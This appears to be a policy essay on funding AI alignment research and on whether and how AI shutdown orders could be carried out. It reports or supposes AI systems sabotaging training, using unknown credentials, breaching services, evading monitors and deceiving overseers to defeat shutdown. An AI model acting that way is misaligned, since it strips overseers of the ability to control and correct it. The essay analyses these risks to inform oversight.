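The Alignment Project awards ordinary grants, in which AISI chooses the projects and researchers do the work. Each grant is worth up to £1 million. AISI can direct money towards neglected questions, but researchers who need a frontier model still have to get access from a company.

Compute grants pay for computing power and can't be used to hire researchers. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Companies offer credits too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promises up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, to be spent on Tinker, the company's own model-training service. These credits cost the company little and are useful to a small team, but the company decides who gets them.

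Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for a contest on designing or training AI systems to avoid the shutdown problem, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. Prizes pay only for results, and they attract people whom no grant committee has heard of. They work less well when a serious attempt takes two years of paid work, and they require judges who can recognise a solution.

A government could also require companies to spend a fixed share of their own budgets on alignment research. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Under Rosenblatt's narrower proposal, computing centres on federal land or with federal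 funding would reserve a percentage of their capacity for alignment research, and companies that adopt good alignment methods would get grants, credits or preference in government contracts.

The effect of the one-third proposal depends on what counts as alignment research. If a company may include all its RLHF, it might reach a third by relabelling work that it already does to please customers. Under a narrow definition, it would have to spend very large sums. If half of OpenAI's estimated $80 billion went on research and development, a third of that would be about $13 billion, more than eighty times Resolution's grant. Under either definition, the company would still choose the projects and could keep the results to itself.

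A levy avoids this last problem, because the company pays and somebody else decides how to spend the money. Since April 2025, Britain has charged gambling companies a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets, replacing a system of voluntary payments. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research. At $35 billion of annual revenue, OpenAI alone would pay $35 million a year under a 0.1% levy, about as much as the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Companies would object to paying for work their competitors could use, but that is the reason for a levy, since each company has little incentive to fund such work voluntarily.

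### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company voluntarily promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

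The wording made the promise hard to enforce even within the company. The 20% was a share of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink to 2% of the total once the company had ten times as many. The promise covered four years without a schedule, so OpenAI could give the team almost nothing in the first year and say the rest would come later. OpenAI also didn't publish how much computing power the 20% represented, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether it kept the promise.

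Better drafting would have fixed most of the problems with OpenAI's promise. A company could publish the number of chip-hours it owes each quarter, have an auditor confirm delivery, and pay the value of any shortfall to an outside research fund. Coefficient Giving can withhold $52 million if Resolution doesn't meet its conditions, but nobody outside OpenAI had comparable power to enforce its promise.

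### Too few people to spend it on

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. If that is roughly right, a $13 billion budget would be about $22 million per person, which they could not spend well even with expensive experiments.

Resolution is a smaller example of the problem. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, equal to between 7% and 13% of McAleese's estimate of the whole field. Its founders, who include Geoffrey Irving, came from Timaeus, another alignment research group, and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. So its first effect was to move experienced people from other groups. They may well do more in the new organisation, but a new grant doesn't create more people with their experience.

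Training programmes are the usual reply. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's provides funding, mentors and computing power, and its fellows typically publish their work. The Alignment Project is trying to recruit from other fields, including cryptography, economics and game theory. A good cryptographer already knows how to reason about an opponent who is trying to cheat, and so may become useful in months, while a new student would need years.

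Rosenblatt's other answer is to have AI agents do the research. He thinks this would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output were useful. But if an expert needs an hour to check each result, finding each useful one takes about a hundred hours of expert time, which is already scarce. Resolution concentrates on theory partly for this reason, since a computer can check a formal proof. The check shows whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions describe a real model.

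A more awkward problem with using AI agents for alignment research is that they may undermine it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was acting as a research agent in the fictional laboratory when it covertly sabotaged training. A model that tends to resist correction is a poor assistant for research on removing that tendency, at least without close supervision.

### Research that also makes models stronger

Rosenblatt presents alignment research's improvements to models as a benefit, but they are a drawback for anyone who wants development to slow down. RLHF, an alignment technique, helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the revenue pays for larger models.

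Alignment research can bring forward both the date when researchers can make a system accept shutdown and the arrival of a system that could prevent its own shutdown. A piece of research helps if it brings the first forward by more months than the second. In the earlier example, researchers needed 18 months and the system was 12 months away. Research that cuts these to 13 and 10 reduces the gap from six months to three. Research that cuts them to 16 and 9 widens it to seven, even though it makes progress on alignment.

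Nobody can measure *a* and *b* in advance, but funders can make sensible guesses. Work on detecting whether a model is hiding something, or on making it drop an unfinished task when asked, probably does little to speed up the next model. General methods for making models follow instructions do more to speed it up. The market already pays for those methods, so public and philanthropic money should lean towards the other work. This weakens Rosenblatt's commercial argument, because the projects that most need outside money have the least commercial appeal.

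Some research restricts what a model can do. AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on a training method called GRAM, which confines dangerous knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off. If it works reliably, a company could offer biology students a model without the module about dangerous pathogens. Dario Amodei has called the approach a promising safety method for models with published weights, though a developer would have to leave the dangerous module out of the published file.

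### Money from the companies under study

A large part of the outside funding comes from AI companies or from people who became rich from them. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, co-founder of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Moskovitz also invested in that round.

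Funders may steer researchers away from embarrassing results. OpenAI says that its money doesn't "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is believable, because AISI runs the selection and OpenAI is one backer among many, but the arrangement could change, as it did at another fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of over $10 million, paid for by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, and administered independently by the Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum, which the same four companies founded, has since managed the fund itself, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

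The source of funding matters less for alignment research than for auditing, because other researchers can test whether a method makes models accept shutdown, whoever paid for it. Funding has more influence over which questions researchers study than over their results. A company has little reason to fund an investigation into whether its main training method causes resistance to shutdown.

A separate risk is that the money may not be available when it is needed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. She concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If an AI system caused a disaster and OpenAI lost half its value, the foundation would lose more than $80 billion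 just as demand for safety research rose. It could protect itself by selling shares early and saving the proceeds. Public funding doesn't depend on share prices in this way, though it does depend on elections.

Researchers who take no money from AI companies would still need access to the companies' models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would study its models from inside the company, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish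 what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it themselves.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. It still helps alignment research, because Apollo will see training data and unreleased models, which grant money could not buy.

### What would count as success

Funders of alignment research have no agreed measure of progress comparable to infection counts in vaccine research, because the rate at which a model resists shutdown varies so much from one test to another. If grants depended on a low rate, researchers could achieve one by training models on the test, and the models might behave no better elsewhere.

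Funders of alignment research often measure effort rather than results. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million concern hiring and computing needs, which are easy to verify but don't show whether anyone has learned how to align a model. Measuring effort is normal for basic research, and demanding quick results would favour the work companies already do. But it is then hard to tell when alignment research has gone far enough to rely on, which is a problem for anyone who would delay other safeguards until that point.

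A funder could get a partial test by paying one team to develop a training method and another to evaluate it in scenarios the first team has never seen. The second team would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the method and one without. It would need more than 3,000 independent runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 1.4% to 0.7%. That is affordable, since *ShutdownMod* ran far more trials. The result would cover only the kinds of situation the testers thought of, and only models too weak to recognize them as tests.

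Resolution also counts finding out why alignment is hard as progress. If its researchers proved that no known method could make a superhuman system accept shutdown, the $160 million would have been well spent, though the result would support Sanders and Casar's position more than Rosenblatt's.

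## Can a shutdown order be carried out?

Alignment research may one day produce models that reliably accept being switched off. Until then, an official who orders a shutdown depends on engineers with the passwords or physical access to carry it out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks shutting down an AI system is easy in one building and close to impossible worldwide. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes him as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "You literally unplug a cable". Most emergencies would fall between these extremes, and how fully an order can be carried out depends on who is running the model and whether anyone knows where.

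### Five places to intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from chips and buildings up to the software that lets a model act. Somebody has technical control at each level and can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can temporarily block one address or cut the connections between many.

The last column below draws on *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper that puts similar measures in order, with the electricity grid as the last resort.

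| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Whoever runs the harness | End one session | Stop all of an organisation's agents | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Model access | Developer, cloud companies | Suspend one account | Stop all inference of the model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
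| Chips and data centres | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Network | Internet providers, data centre operator | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator | Cut power to one site | Cut power to a district | The site has backup power |

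Colgan and colleagues explain that a capable system could defeat several of the five levels at once by deceiving the people watching it, and an adversarial system would have reason to try. Multiplying the levels' individual failure rates could therefore understate the risk. If each level failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies, but deception could make them fail together more often. The signs of this so far come from tests, in which agents have used credentials their operators did not know about.

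### An agent on the developer's own service

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act is in force and a customer's agent, running on the developer's servers, starts breaking into hospital computers. One of the hospitals calls CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Officials have to work out whose agent it is, which could easily take longer than everything else. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. Better monitoring should shorten that. According to Axios, OpenAI claims that its current monitor, an AI system that reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI overhauled its response system after the breach and already knew what to look for. Anthropic reports weaker results for its own monitor. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, it caught 8 of the attacks every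 time and missed 20 of them every time.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must then make the finding and hold the consultations that the bill requires. Doing this within a few hours would be quick. Officials would also be arguing about whether the event was serious enough, since there are no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*).

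Next, someone has to reach a person at the company who can act. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who spots a problem in another company's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. ControlAI campaigns for shutdown powers and gives no data for this estimate. A company phone line staffed day and night would remove most of this delay for officials.

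An engineer who knows which account to shut down can end its sessions and revoke its keys within minutes. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Cutting that limit to five minutes would save only 25 minutes, and the process took a week in July. If officials can't identify the account, the company has to choose between stopping the whole model and letting the attack continue while it looks for the account.

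The order applies only to the developer's service. The hospitals still have to cancel any passwords the agent has obtained. The harness may also run on the customer's machine and connect to another company's model. But the machine's owner can stop the harness, and other developers can refuse to serve it. The law professor Thinh Nguyen therefore goes too far when he concludes, in Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, that because the agent can switch models, only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. Still, officials may have to contact several developers, and the bill doesn't require a company to act on an order addressed to a competitor.

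### The same model on several clouds

Suppose the fault is in the model itself, so officials want to stop all inference, and the model runs on the developer's own servers and on three companies' clouds. The developer has to ask each cloud company to stop serving the model, or cut off access directly if the contract allows it. This probably takes hours. In June, Anthropic announced its shutdown on the day the directive arrived.

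But a shutdown isn't complete until the slowest host has stopped running the model. If each of the four hosts has a 90% chance of stopping within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 0.9⁴, or 66%. A cloud company that earns $500 million a year from the model might fall under the AI Kill Switch Act in its own right. Officials could then send it a separate order, which would be safer than relying on the developer to pass one on.

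Some customers also run a private copy of a model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The agent then breaks into hundreds of organisations. A shutdown order to the developer would accomplish nothing, because the developer controls neither the agent nor the machines it runs on. The firm itself may earn too little for the bill to cover it.

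If the firm doesn't act, the data centre's operator can switch off the firm's machines in minutes if it is willing. If it isn't, the government needs a court order. A federal judge can issue a temporary one within a day or two without hearing the other side, but government lawyers would first have to persuade the judge that they had found the right machines and had the legal authority to stop them. To disconnect the site from the internet, the government would have to reach every company that carries its traffic, under laws that Colgan and colleagues consider unsuitable, untested or both.

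Cutting the electricity is the worst of these options. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. Data centres also have their own generators, which kept sites running when they lost grid power in two recent events. In a shared building, a successful power cut would also stop every other tenant's machines. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider cutting grid power a weak backstop and going to court the realistic option when a company won't act. Their argument applies only to an agent that can't quickly set itself up somewhere else.

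### Published weights

Within an hour or two, the developer of an open-weight model could shut down its own hosted copy and delete the file from its website, and a site such as Hugging Face could remove the download page. This would stop new downloads from those sites but would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Officials would next target commercial hosts that serve the model, which they can find because the hosts advertise. Most hosts would probably cooperate in an emergency, though contacting them one by one could take days. Few would earn enough from the model to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act.

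After that, there is almost no one to send an order to. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common practice, and fit on one good gaming graphics card. Nobody keeps a register of machines with such cards, and many are outside the United States. Mondaq's *Kill Switches in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a kill switch in a local device needs remote access and depends on the user not disabling it.

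Officials would then have to treat the agent like any other malicious software, by protecting its targets and seizing the servers it uses. This can work, but slowly. In January 2021, after about two years of preparation, police in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, but it was operating again by November.

A faster worldwide stop would probably do severe damage. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined options that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with global reach. One was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. He found significant limitations and risks in every option.

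### When a hospital or a bank loses the model

Even a shutdown order that works leaves customers without the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, mentions backup systems and earlier versions for this reason. For example, Greenberg Traurig notes that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, remained available under the June directive, so customers whose software could use either model had a fallback.

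An earlier version is a poor substitute if it has the same fault. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also defeat those of the earlier version, and a tendency that comes from the company's training methods probably affects both. The developer also has to keep the earlier version running, with enough chips to serve everyone who moves to it at once. It can reuse the suspended model's chips, but engineers need time to load the earlier version onto them.

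Some work has no obvious safe state. Suppose a bank uses the model to review 10,000 suspicious payments an hour, and the model stops answering. If the bank approves everything, fraud gets through, but if it blocks everything, some people don't receive their wages. Twenty employees who each check 30 payments an hour can handle 600, so the backlog grows by 9,400 an hour. The bank could have them check only the largest payments and hold the rest for a day, but it needs to decide this before the model is shut down.

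Hospitals have to make this choice task by task. A program that drafts discharge letters can stay off for a weekend, while one that warns nurses about sepsis needs a replacement within minutes, perhaps an older alarm based on fixed rules. Nurses can take over only if they still practise the work without the model.

Customers may get no warning, because the bill doesn't delay a shutdown while the company notifies them. That is reasonable when waiting would let an attack continue. A less disruptive order could keep the model running for hospitals and cut off everyone else, provided the developer already had a list of critical customers and none of them was the source of the problem.

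### Chemical plants and stock exchanges

In the chemical plants that inspired the idea of an AI kill switch, a sensor measures something such as pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes automatically if the reading is too high. Engineers keep this system separate from the plant's ordinary controls so that one fault can't disable both. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends the same separation for AI agents, with the switch outside the model's reasoning loop, where the agent can't override it.

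Plant engineers also test their valves regularly, because a valve that has seized looks normal until someone needs it. The same arithmetic applies to software. If a mechanism silently breaks λ times a year on average, and engineers test and repair it every *T* years, it is out of order for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

Developers change their software constantly. If a change breaks the shutdown mechanism once a year on average, the mechanism would be out of order 37% of the time with yearly tests and about 4% of the time with monthly tests.

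The comparison fails in other respects. Pressure is easy to measure, but nobody has an equivalent gauge for loss of control. A plant stays in one place and has a known safe state. Gas in a pipe has no goal that a closed valve would frustrate, so engineers can calculate how often the valve will fail without having to account for an opponent.

Stock exchanges have a way to halt a system that is spread across many companies. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. They did this four times in March 2020. The rule works because the threshold is a public number and all the exchanges stop together. AI developers have no such number, and a halt ordered by Washington would not stop Chinese developers. Investors also keep their shares during a trading halt, whereas a patient's condition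 can change if an AI system used in their care is paused for 15 minutes.

Halts can provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within its first week, after traders who saw a halt coming rushed to sell before it. An agent that chooses actions by their results would have the same reason to hurry if it could tell it was approaching a shutdown threshold.

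Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 more closely resembles a misbehaving agent. On 1 August, a faulty program at the firm traded shares for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Staff made the problem worse by removing new code from servers where it was working properly. An AI agent causing losses at that rate would pass the bill's $100 million damage threshold in ten minutes, well within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its responders. A federal rule already required firms like Knight to have automatic controls on their trading, but Knight's controls did not stop the losses, and regulators later fined it $12 million for breaking the rule.

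### Standards for identifying agents

When a model's weights are public, the Stop Rogue AI Act would be more useful than an order to the developer, because its standards for tracking agents and revoking their access would help the organisations whose networks agents enter. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 9 September 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and a continuous inventory that other software can read.

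The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write the standards. Most companies could ignore them, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. That could spread the standards fairly widely, since many large software companies sell to the government.

An inventory would help indirectly against intruders, which won't register themselves. Once a hospital knows all its legitimate agents, it can block the rest without first finding out whose they are. Hugging Face shut out the July intruders without knowing whose they were. The logs would also help officials trace an attack to a developer. Some of the bill's supporters, including the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, would probably sell products that meet the standards. This doesn't make the standards a bad idea, but NIST should expect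 the companies to favour ones that suit their products.

### Switches in chips

Several researchers want to build an off switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for chips with a certificate that a regulator would periodically renew. Mark Nitzberg of UC Berkeley suggests in Scientific American that each chip should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

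Such a chip stops by default, so officials would not have to reach an unwilling operator or know which model was running. Even an open-weight model on a private machine would stop if the machine used one of these chips.

The difficulty is choosing how long a licence should last. If each chip needed a message every minute and one message in a million failed to arrive, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 144 accidental stoppages a day. Each could interrupt a model that runs across dozens of chips. Letting a chip miss a few messages would prevent most of these stoppages, but an outage at the authority that sends the messages would still stop every chip. A licence that lasted a day would tolerate much longer interruptions, but officials might then have to wait a day for a shutdown.

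Chip licences also have the drawback of stopping everything a chip is doing, including work for a hospital. HotHardware warns that the licences could attract hackers and let repressive governments shut down projects they dislike. The think tank says that versions of the technology already exist but would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. The scheme would do little in the next few years, because it wouldn't cover chips already in use unless their makers could add a licence to them.

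### Rehearsing an emergency

Gruetzemacher (2026) complains that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. California's verification plan could lead to drills at a single developer. These would help with part of the problem, but they would not show whether officials could choose the right target or get several companies to act together.

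*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which RAND rehearsed the government's role. The exercises began in spring 2025, and participants played the President's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

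One of the first things the participants wanted to know was who was responsible, because the right responses were incompatible. An attack by China would call for a military response, while rogue agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Some steps made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the systems under attack, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively, or that it could carry out a large-scale shutdown at all. They also lacked a list of what to disconnect first and a quick way to work with the companies that owned the systems. Participants said the United States had neither thought through a shutdown plan nor built the capabilities for one.

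These exercises are better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, and participants had no real system to switch off. In a cheaper and narrower exercise, CISA, a developer and three cloud companies would work together to close one real test account, starting from a hospital's phone call. This would at least measure how long each step takes, which is now a guess.

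## Who should decide, and on what evidence?

A rehearsal can show how long it takes to close an account, but not whether closing it is right. Someone has to judge whether the danger justifies the damage a shutdown does, usually before the facts are clear.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule for acting under uncertainty is to order a shutdown when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of serious harm if the model keeps running, *L* is the loss from that harm, *e* is the share of the loss that a shutdown would avert, and *C* is the cost of shutting down. In a hypothetical case where a shutdown costs $1 billion and would avert half of a $20 billion loss, shutting down is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%.

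An official who acted at exactly that threshold would stop a harmless model nine times out of ten. Each order would be correct given the evidence available at the time, even though most would look like mistakes a month later.

The rule also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Supporters of a government power tend to have a very large *L* in mind. If the possible loss is $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a weak warning is enough to justify a shutdown. Critics of a mandate point to *C*. If hospitals and banks depend on the model and losing it costs $4 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. The British government's objection in September was about *e*, since a model blocked in Britain would keep running elsewhere. For a model with published weights, *e* might be only 0.05, and a shutdown would barely pay for itself even if the harm were certain. Sanders and Casar fear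 that *e* would be close to zero for a superintelligent system, so they want to stop it before anyone builds it.

Narrow measures are justified at much lower probabilities. If closing one suspicious account costs $1 million and averts a fifth of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.025%. An official should nearly always start with narrow measures and then ask whether the remaining danger justifies more.

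The value of *p* is the hardest number to find, and the published rates of shutdown resistance don't provide it. An official might honestly put *p* anywhere between 2% and 30%, and the rule leads to opposite conclusions at those two values.

### Five candidates

| Who decides | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, once it knows its system is involved | Minutes to hours | Loses revenue by stopping and bears only part of the harm | To shareholders, and later perhaps in court |
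| Homeland Security | Stronger on cyberattacks than on AI models | Hours, after consultations | Fears blame for a disaster; open to political pressure | To the President, Congress and judges |
| Technical agency | Good, if it has tested the model | Hours, if it has the power | May grow close to the companies it tests | To the President, Congress and judges |
| Independent board | Depends on its staff | Slower, if members must vote | Better protected from pressure while its members can't be dismissed at will | Published votes and reasons |
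| Court | Learns from the parties | A day or two at best | Little stake in the outcome | Published reasons and appeal |

The developer's incentives distort the calculation even if everyone there is honest. Suppose the company would have to pay for only $2 billion of the $20 billion loss, and a shutdown would cost it $400 million. With *e* still at 0.5, its threshold is 40%, four times the threshold for society as a whole. The developer can also be unaware of what its systems are doing. In July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were out, even though it understood them better than anyone. They roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to an op-ed on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

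Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would decide through CISA, which knows how to respond to an intrusion but has much less experience judging what a frontier model might do next. The Act doesn't give CISA a testing programme.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create such a programme at the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. The department would run classified and blind tests and try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least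 as strong as those of real attackers. A developer that refused to take part could not release the system, even as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

That would give the department an unusually good basis for estimating *p*. But according to LegisLetter's summary, developers would have to take part in the tests and would not have to pass them. The summary mentions no power to switch off a model already in use. The department would have to develop options for extreme cases, including nationalisation, and send Congress a permanent plan within 360 days. Lieu's bill would provide a power to order shutdowns but no test results on which to base them, so the two would work better together than alone.

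Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill on a separate AI safety bill. Cruz said any committee vote on it would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

Technical agencies can also be slow to act against companies they know well. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, the agency took three days to ground it, by which time China and the European Union had already done so.

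An independent board might resist such pressure better. A bill to create an AI Safety Board did not pass the Senate in September 2026, but older boards show the main choices. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes recommendations, but it can't ground an aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down at once. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025 without giving a reason. A board whose members the President can dismiss at will is not much more independent than a department.

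Judges are hard to remove from office, but they know only what the parties tell them and can't act until somebody brings a case, so they are better suited to reviewing a shutdown than to starting one.

### Who has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez provides the best available record of who stops AI systems. He started with the 1,480 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

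In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private decision, usually the developer's, in 76 cases
- a government agency in 58
- a court in 41
- a platform or cloud provider in 34
- an automatic cutoff inside the system in 32

Private actors stopped slightly more systems than public bodies, 110 compared with 99. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts. The automatic cutoff, which is closest to what people imagine a "kill switch" to be, was the least common.

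The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop harmful systems, because a database of harms leaves out most dangers that somebody quietly ended in time. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child. Perez doesn't count that as a stop, though it may have protected other children.

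### Was the missing piece legal or technical?

In the October version, no stop was used in 972 incidents. A stop was available in 340 of these and missing in the other 632, which make up 52% of all incidents. These figures don't support the Financial Express report, which described an earlier draft, that about 80% of the incidents had "no usable stop".

In 506 of those 632, or four in five, Perez found that the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the technology. His typical example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors and challenged it in court, but no institution existed to suspend it.

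The four-in-five figure depends heavily on a rule for deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms. The coding instructions classified all such harms as legal gaps because platforms can delete a fake video and mainly lack a duty to do so. That choice is defensible, but Perez also recorded that reliable screening before publication isn't technically feasible. The rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would reduce the legal share from 80% to 41%, and excluding them would reduce it to 67%.

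The coding is also shaky here. The two models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60% of incidents, and there is no agreement figure for the finer choice between legal and technical. When Perez rechecked 24 hard cases on which the models' answers had matched, he changed the coding of five. He deserves credit, though, for depositing his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and for publishing most of the numbers needed to criticise his coding.

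The finding is reversed for agents. Among systems that acted over many steps with little supervision, the gap was legal in 5 cases and technical in 30. Only six of the 30 were software agents, and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. The data also end before the Hugging Face breach. The study is therefore good evidence that the law has neglected deepfakes and risk scores, but it provides little evidence about who should be able to stop a coding agent. It does suggest that legal authority over agents will often be useless unless somebody first builds the means to stop them.

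### Evidence from outside the company

Whoever decides will rely on evidence that comes mostly from the developer. Perez points out that even the duty to act often depends on the company's own assessment. California's SB 53 doesn't specify what the state office that receives incident reports should do with them.

He would give more weight to the organisations that use AI systems, such as hospitals and banks, which often notice a fault before the developer does. His proposal builds on the EU's AI Act, which now requires a hospital to report a serious incident to the developer before the regulator. He would have the hospital report to both at the same time. If its evidence was credible, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings.

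This would help with *p*, and the same organisations know most about *C*. But a hospital that relies on a model has its own reason to play down a fault, because it would lose the service if the model were shut down.

### Political use

Many of the facts that matter in these decisions are secret or disputed, so an official could order a shutdown to punish a company and call it a safety measure. The unclear triggers that Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen object to would make this easier. Public pressure could also lead officials to order unjustified shutdowns. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, so a dramatic order might be popular whether or not it was justified.

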